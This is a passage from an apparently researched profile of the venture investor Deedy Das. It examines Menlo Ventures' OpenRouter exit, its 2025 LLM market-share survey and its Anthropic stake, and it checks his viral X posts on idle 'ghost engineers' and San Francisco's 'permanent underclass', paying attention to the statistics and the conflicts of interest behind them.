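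OpenRouter grew very fast. CapitalG, an investment arm of Google's parent company, led its $113 million Series B at a $1.3 billion valuation. The round closed in February 2026 and became public in May. On 19 August, OpenRouter (2026) announced that the payments company Stripe had agreed to buy it and that it expected the sale to close within weeks. Neither company gave a price. Fortune's *Stripe clinches over $7 billion deal to buy AI firm OpenRouter* (2026) reported more than $7 billion, and The Next Web's *Stripe seals its OpenRouter deal for a reported $7.5bn or more* cited estimates of $7.5 billion and over $8 billion. Albergotti (2026), in *Stripe agrees to acquire OpenRouter for $8 billion*, called the price hefty. It is about 45 to 50 times the annual revenue Sacra estimates from August's sales.

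This is probably the best result on Das's list. Suppose Menlo owned 15 per cent after the Series A, its usual target, and the Series B reduced that to a little under 14. Its share of a $7.5 billion sale would be about $1 billion. (The 15 per cent is an assumption, and the real stake could be much smaller.)

### The 2025 market survey

Das also helped write one of the firm's widely cited research reports, the *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update*, with Tully, Murphy and their colleagues Derek Xiao and Joff Redfern (Menlo Ventures, 2025). Its main finding, published on 31 July 2025, was that Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI among businesses that use large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude.

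The figures come from a survey of 150 technical decision-makers between 30 June and 10 July. They worked at companies with at least 5,000 employees or at startups that had raised at least $5 million. Each respondent estimated how much of their company's AI work ran on each model, and Menlo gave more weight to larger applications. The figures therefore measure each model's share of use in working products, not of spending. The earlier figures below come from Menlo's November 2024 report, which Willison (2024) quotes.

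| | End of 2023 | November 2024 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 50% | 34% | 25% |
| Anthropic | 12% | 24% | 32% |

Google had 20 per cent in the 2025 survey, Meta 9 and the Chinese company DeepSeek 1. Menlo attributed Anthropic's rise mainly to programming, where it had 42 per cent and OpenAI had 21. Menlo also estimated that business spending on access to models had more than doubled in about six months, from $3.5 billion to $8.4 billion a year.

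If the survey's 150 respondents had been chosen at random and each used one model, the standard error on the 7-point lead would be about 6 points, so the lead could easily be due to chance. The real error could be smaller, because respondents could split their work among several models, or larger, because the weighting gives a few big applications a lot of influence. Menlo gave no margin of error, yet when it promoted Das it said that Anthropic had pulled ahead "substantially". The lead in programming is three times as big and much harder to attribute to chance.

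Only 11 per cent of respondents in the report had switched suppliers in the past year, yet OpenAI's share had fallen by 9 points in eight months. This could be because companies kept their old work on OpenAI's models and started new projects on Anthropic's, or because the set of respondents changed.

The more obvious objection is that Menlo had invested heavily in Anthropic, the company that came first. Gülen (2025), in *Anthropic leads enterprise LLMs with 32% market share*, pointed out that Menlo had led one of Anthropic's funding rounds and joined another. *Evolving LLM Market*, published by AI CERTs, which sells AI certifications, said outright that this raised questions about bias. Menlo had disclosed the connection with an asterisk next to Anthropic's name and a note that it backed the company. The disclosure was honest, but it doesn't tell readers how Menlo found its 150 respondents.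 If many came from its own network, they would include founders who get free Anthropic credits, and the survey would lean towards Anthropic even if everyone answered truthfully.

Menlo also used the survey commercially, in its pitch to Washington State five weeks later. It presented its research as part of its strategy for winning in AI, and noted that the update was the top search result for "llm market share" and had been cited by more than 250 sites.

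The finding may still be right. Anthropic's revenue was growing extremely fast in 2025, and by May 2026 investors valued the company at $965 billion. These figures support the direction of the survey, but they don't show who was ahead among large companies in July 2025. They also reflect products the survey left out, and the valuation reflects hopes about the future.

### Menlo's Anthropic stake

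Menlo has invested about $1 billion in Anthropic since 2023, ten times as much as in any other company, and the stake is now worth about $14 billion. Renbarger (2026) reports these figures in *Menlo Ventures Sees IRR of 40%+ on Recent Funds*, citing a source familiar with the firm's results. Menlo's 2015 and 2018 funds did only moderately well, but its recent funds show annual returns above 40 per cent, largely because of Anthropic.

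In June 2026 Menlo announced that it had raised $3 billion, the most in its 50 years, for two funds, one for early-stage companies and one for companies already growing quickly. Their combined target had been $1.5 billion when Menlo pitched them to Washington State. Dina (2026), in *Menlo Ventures $3bn fund*, wrote that the Anthropic bet had in effect funded the raise. The Washington State Investment Board's *Private Markets Committee Meeting Minutes* (2025) record that an adviser to the board was positive about Menlo's focus on AI but warned that it brought some concentration risk. The adviser also recommended watching whether Anthology stayed in line with the firm's main strategy.

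Menlo's stake in Anthropic gives Das a lasting conflict of interest. Partners in venture firms usually get a share of their funds' profits, so he may gain personally when Anthropic does well. He also invests in and writes about companies that compete with Anthropic, supply it or buy from it. He can still be right about them, but readers should know about the stake when he compares AI companies.

It also makes his own results hard to see. Renbarger obtained figures for whole funds, not for each partner, and she couldn't learn Anthology's returns. Much of Anthology's money comes from Menlo's sixteenth fund, which also owns Anthropic shares, so that fund could do very well even if every startup Das chose failed. Goodfire's $1.25 billion valuation is based on the price investors agreed on for new shares, and Menlo can't realize its gain until someone buys its stake. OpenRouter is different because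 Stripe has agreed to buy the whole company, but it is one deal, and Das shared it with Murphy. Menlo describes the rounds it leads as commitments of seven to ten years, which would mean waiting until 2031 to 2034 for the results of Das's 2024 investments.

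## How @deedydas gained a large following on X

Das had an online audience long before he made any investments. His first viral post was the 2013 Quora piece about the Indian exams, and for some years afterwards he wrote in several places. His CV from around 2015 lists a Quora page, a personal site under his full name and a Twitter account called @debarghya_das. At that time he used "deedydas" only as his GitHub username. He wrote his longer essays, such as the 2019 one about leaving Google, before most of the short posts he is now known for.

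It is unclear when he began using the handle @deedydas on X. His GitHub profile still linked to @debarghya_das in June 2024, but the profile may have been out of date, since it also still listed Glean as his employer three months after he had left. He was using @deedydas by the end of that year. X lets people rename an account and keep their followers, so @deedydas may well be @debarghya_das under a new name.

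### Followers and views

| | X | LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|
| Undated, between mid-2023 and September 2025 | 122,300 | 50,300 |
| September 2025 | More than 200,000 | 100,000 |
| June 2026 | About 243,500 | No figure |

The earliest counts come from *Who is Deedy Das?*, a profile by Favikon, a company that ranks influencers for marketers. The profile is undated, but it calls the platform X, so it was written after Twitter took that name in July 2023. It has some errors, such as calling Das a founding engineer at Google, but a follower count is hard to get wrong. The September 2025 figures are from Menlo Ventures' announcement of his promotion.

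There are no follower counts from his years at Google or for most of his time at Glean, so it is impossible to say how much of his audience he had before he became an investor. Between September 2025 and June 2026 he gained at most 43,500 followers on X, an increase of about 22 per cent. Growth probably came in bursts, because Favikon found none on X in the period it measured, while his LinkedIn following grew by almost 12 per cent in a month.

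His biographies tend to measure his audience in views. His INSEAD page, from when he was still a principal, credits his writing with more than 100 million views, and his Slush page for 2026 lists more than 750 million on X alone. Speakers usually supply their own biographies, so these figures probably come from him. Views on X also outnumber readers, because X counts a view each time a post appears on someone's screen, whether or not they read it, and can count the same person many times.

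Still, 750 million views is believable. Favikon counted 21 posts a week. At that rate, he would have written nearly 4,400 posts in four years, and they would have needed about 170,000 views each on average. He averaged 134,500 views a post on LinkedIn, where he had fewer than half as many followers. A few very popular posts also raise the average a lot. One joke about Facebook's coding interviews got 2.8 million views, about 16 times the average he needed.

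### What he posts

Das posts three times a day, which gives him many chances to go viral, and he writes about subjects that many people in technology already have opinions about. Favikon mentions coding interviews, engineering culture, immigration and cultural stereotypes. He was more earnest on LinkedIn, where he posted about Nvidia's purchase of the networking company Mellanox and wrote a tribute to the computer scientist Randy Pausch.

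By mid-2026 he was writing mostly about AI. The news site Digg automatically sorted 200 of his posts by subject. About 20 per cent covered the valuations of AI startups, 17 per cent benchmarks (standard tests for comparing AI models), 13 per cent coding agents and 12 per cent Claude. Another 9 per cent covered H-1B visas, which American companies use to hire skilled foreign workers.

These shares come from a single sample that a machine sorted. At three posts a day, 200 posts cover a little over two months, so a big model release or a change in visa policy could change the shares considerably. The categories also overlap, since a post about Claude's score on a programming test would fit three of them. The difference between 13 and 12 per cent is two posts, which is too small to matter. But the general picture is probably right, and it matches the subjects listed in his Slush biography: technology,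 AI, startups and immigration.

He usually summarizes a number, a paper or a piece of news in a few lines and adds his own comment as someone who has worked in the industry. That comment sets him apart from the many accounts that post the same news. Das has interviewed at Facebook, worked on Google Search and moved to America from India, so he can often write about a subject from experience. The drawback is that when he relies on people he knows, readers can't check his claims as they could check a paper.

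He talked about his posting in a February 2026 interview for Sourcery's *Inside Anthropic's $100M Anthology Fund w/ Menlo Ventures*. According to the programme's notes, he spent almost eleven minutes on how X became a "leverage point" for him, starting with the exam post. He also worried about falling populations and said that what people in AI know and care about differs from what matters in the world. That may be why he doesn't post only about AI, although Digg's figures suggest that he nearly does.

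### Engineers who do almost nothing

In November 2024 Das wrote on X that he personally knew many software engineers who "literally make ~2 code changes a month, few emails, few meetings". He said they worked remotely for less than five hours a week and earned about $200,000 to $300,000 a year. That is at least $770 an hour. He listed 13 companies where he said this was common. The Washington Post quoted the post the following month and asked him for an interview, but he didn't respond.

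He was relying on people he knew, but data soon followed. Yegor Denisov-Blanch, a researcher at Stanford, posted that about 9.5 per cent of software engineers "do virtually nothing", and called them ghost engineers. His post got nearly 4 million views. According to 404 Media's *Are Overemployed ‘Ghost Engineers’ Making Six Figures to Do Nothing?*, hundreds of companies had let his team examine their private code, the work of more than 50,000 engineers. The team counted someone as a ghost if they produced less than a tenth of what the median engineer did. yieldcode.blog's *Ghost engineers*, a developer's critique of the findings, puts the rate at 14 per cent among fully remote engineers and 6 per cent among those in offices.

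So Das was right that such engineers exist, and right to connect them with remote work. The study couldn't confirm the rest of his post, because code records don't show how many hours someone worked, and a rate averaged over hundreds of companies is weak evidence about the 13 he picked out.

They also miss work that isn't code. McKenzie, one of the Post's interviewees, said that some senior engineers "can very reasonably commit no code" because they are planning a system or training new staff. When readers discussed the article on the discussion site Tildes, in *Are ghost engineers real*, one agreed with McKenzie but had also worked with several people whose other contributions amounted to nothing. On an investors' forum, a reader of *Are ‘ghost engineers’ real?* pointed out that two changes a month might be plenty, depending on what the changes do. These objections suggest that 9.5 per cent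 is too high an estimate of how many engineers are idle, but they don't show that none are.

The figures became less accurate as they spread. About 58 per cent of the ghost engineers, or between 5 and 6 per cent of all the engineers studied, made fewer than three commits (saved changes to the code) a month. Indie Hackers, a site for people who run small online businesses, misreported this as more than half of all engineers. It also reported that the researchers, inspired by Das's post, had calculated that 12 of the companies he named could save $465 billion a year by removing their ghost engineers.

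That can't be right. Even at $300,000 each, $465 billion would pay for 1.55 million idle engineers. For those to be 9.5 per cent of their engineers, the 12 companies would need to employ about 16 million. Indie Hackers also gave a cautious estimate of $90 billion a year for the whole world, less than a fifth of the figure for 12 companies. The $465 billion would make more sense as a one-off rise in the companies' stock-market value. Das didn't produce this figure, but it started from his list.

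He hasn't softened his view since. He told Sourcery that "Most engineers don't do sh*t", and that he knew people at Google who hadn't written code for a whole year and others who hadn't written any for ten. "Most" goes far beyond the Stanford data, in which fewer than 10 per cent of engineers were ghosts. He had worked as an engineer and manager for only about nine years, so he must have relied partly on what people told him for the ten-year cases.

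Das also had a financial interest here, because Menlo had invested in OpenHands and Anthropic, which can sell their products more easily if employers believe that many of their programmers do nothing. That probably isn't why he wrote the post, since he was already complaining about slow work and bad incentives at Google in 2019, when he had no such investments. But readers who saw only an ex-Google engineer's confession missed his financial interest.

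### The "permanent underclass"

In May 2026 Das wrote a longer post about the mood in San Francisco. He estimated that over five years about 10,000 people at companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia had reached "retirement wealth of well above $20 million" (quoted in Moneywise's *Viral social media post sparks debate*). He wrote that everyone else felt they could earn just under $500,000 a year for their whole lives and never reach that level.

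Much of the post was about how people felt. The Decoder's *AI made a tiny slice of Silicon Valley filthy rich* quotes him on a "deep malaise" about work, in which people asked why they should work "for peanuts" and wished they had joined Anthropic two years earlier. Middle managers felt stuck, with families to support and little experience of AI, while their companies were cutting layers of management. The American Bazaar, a news site for Indian Americans, noted that he had also written about the winners, some of whom had become rich so young that they no longer knew what to do with themselves.

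The press argued mostly about whether someone earning $500,000 could belong to a "permanent underclass". This was a little unfair to Das, who was passing on a phrase already going around, especially among younger workers. *Is 500K in SF the permanent underclass* (2026) treats the idea as a worry spreading through the technology world, and Das's post described that worry.

The estimate of 10,000 people is rough but not absurd. If each had at least $20 million, together they would have at least $200 billion, and investors valued Anthropic alone at $965 billion that month. Salaries and yearly share awards alone wouldn't be enough. Tech Brew puts the average share award at OpenAI at $1.5 million in 2025, and at that rate it would take more than 13 years to collect $20 million. The people Das had in mind must have received shares early, before they multiplied in value.

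The comparison with everyone else is weaker because he chose such a high threshold. An engineer on $500,000 who saves $150,000 a year and earns 5 per cent on it after inflation would have about $18 million after 40 years, so Das is right that she never quite reaches $20 million. But she would pass $5 million after about 20 years, which is enough for almost anyone to retire on, even if she can't get as rich as a neighbour who joined Anthropic in time.

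His account of the mood has better support. Tech Brew, drawing on a New York Times report, describes people in San Francisco who feel insecure despite earning $180,000, more than roughly four fifths of American households. One engineer no longer felt "good enough to live here" without a job at an AI company. These are also anecdotes, but they come from other people and another reporter.

In both this post and the one about idle engineers, Das gave round numbers and described people he knew. The exam post that first made him known was based on a full set of marks, so critics could argue only about what the marks meant. Posts like the later two are much quicker to write and can still be right, but they give others less to check.

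### Posting as an investor

A large following is useful to a venture capitalist. Investors compete to get into the best startups, and founders are more likely to reply to someone they already read. Das got his own job partly through direct messages on Twitter. When Menlo announced his promotion, it called him a "trusted voice" that founders, engineers and other investors turn to, and gave his follower counts right after his investments. Winsome Marketing, a marketing firm's blog, says his posts bring in technical founders who might otherwise avoid venture capital. This is likely, but the blog doesn't name any founder who came to Menlo this way.

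Turner Novak is a clearer example of how an audience can help an investor. In an interview with Barry, who hosts a podcast about making money from an audience, Novak explained how he failed to get a job in venture capital, started his own firm and used his following to raise money for it. He had about 130,000 followers on Twitter, roughly half as many as Das has now. Some investors value this kind of attention enough to hire ghostwriters. Newcomer's *VC Twitter Ghostwriters (w/Logan Bartlett)* discusses an anonymous account by one such ghostwriter, which led people to ask who was paying $100,000 for a single thread.

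Favikon estimated that a sponsored post from Das would cost $875, but Menlo's ownership of shares in a company gives him a far bigger reason to care what people think of it. In Digg's sample, 62 per cent of his posts were about startup valuations, benchmarks, coding agents or Claude, and Menlo has a financial interest in all four. His INSEAD biography also lists him as an adviser to Aisera and Sana, which sell AI software to businesses.

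He is open about this in interviews. He told Stack Overflow that Anthropic was "a big company that we back", and said that Menlo had invested in Pinecone and the data-processing company Unstructured when he mentioned them. He told Sourcery that Goodfire was his biggest bet. That interview came out on the day Goodfire announced its new funding. Sourcery attributed the timing to "complete luck", and listeners could at least tell that he was an investor.

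His disclosure practice on X is harder to establish. Disclosure matters more there because people often see a shared post on its own. They can tell from his job title that he invests in startups, but not that his firm has a large stake in Anthropic. A post that compares Claude with its rivals would need only a few words of disclosure, like the note in Menlo's market survey.
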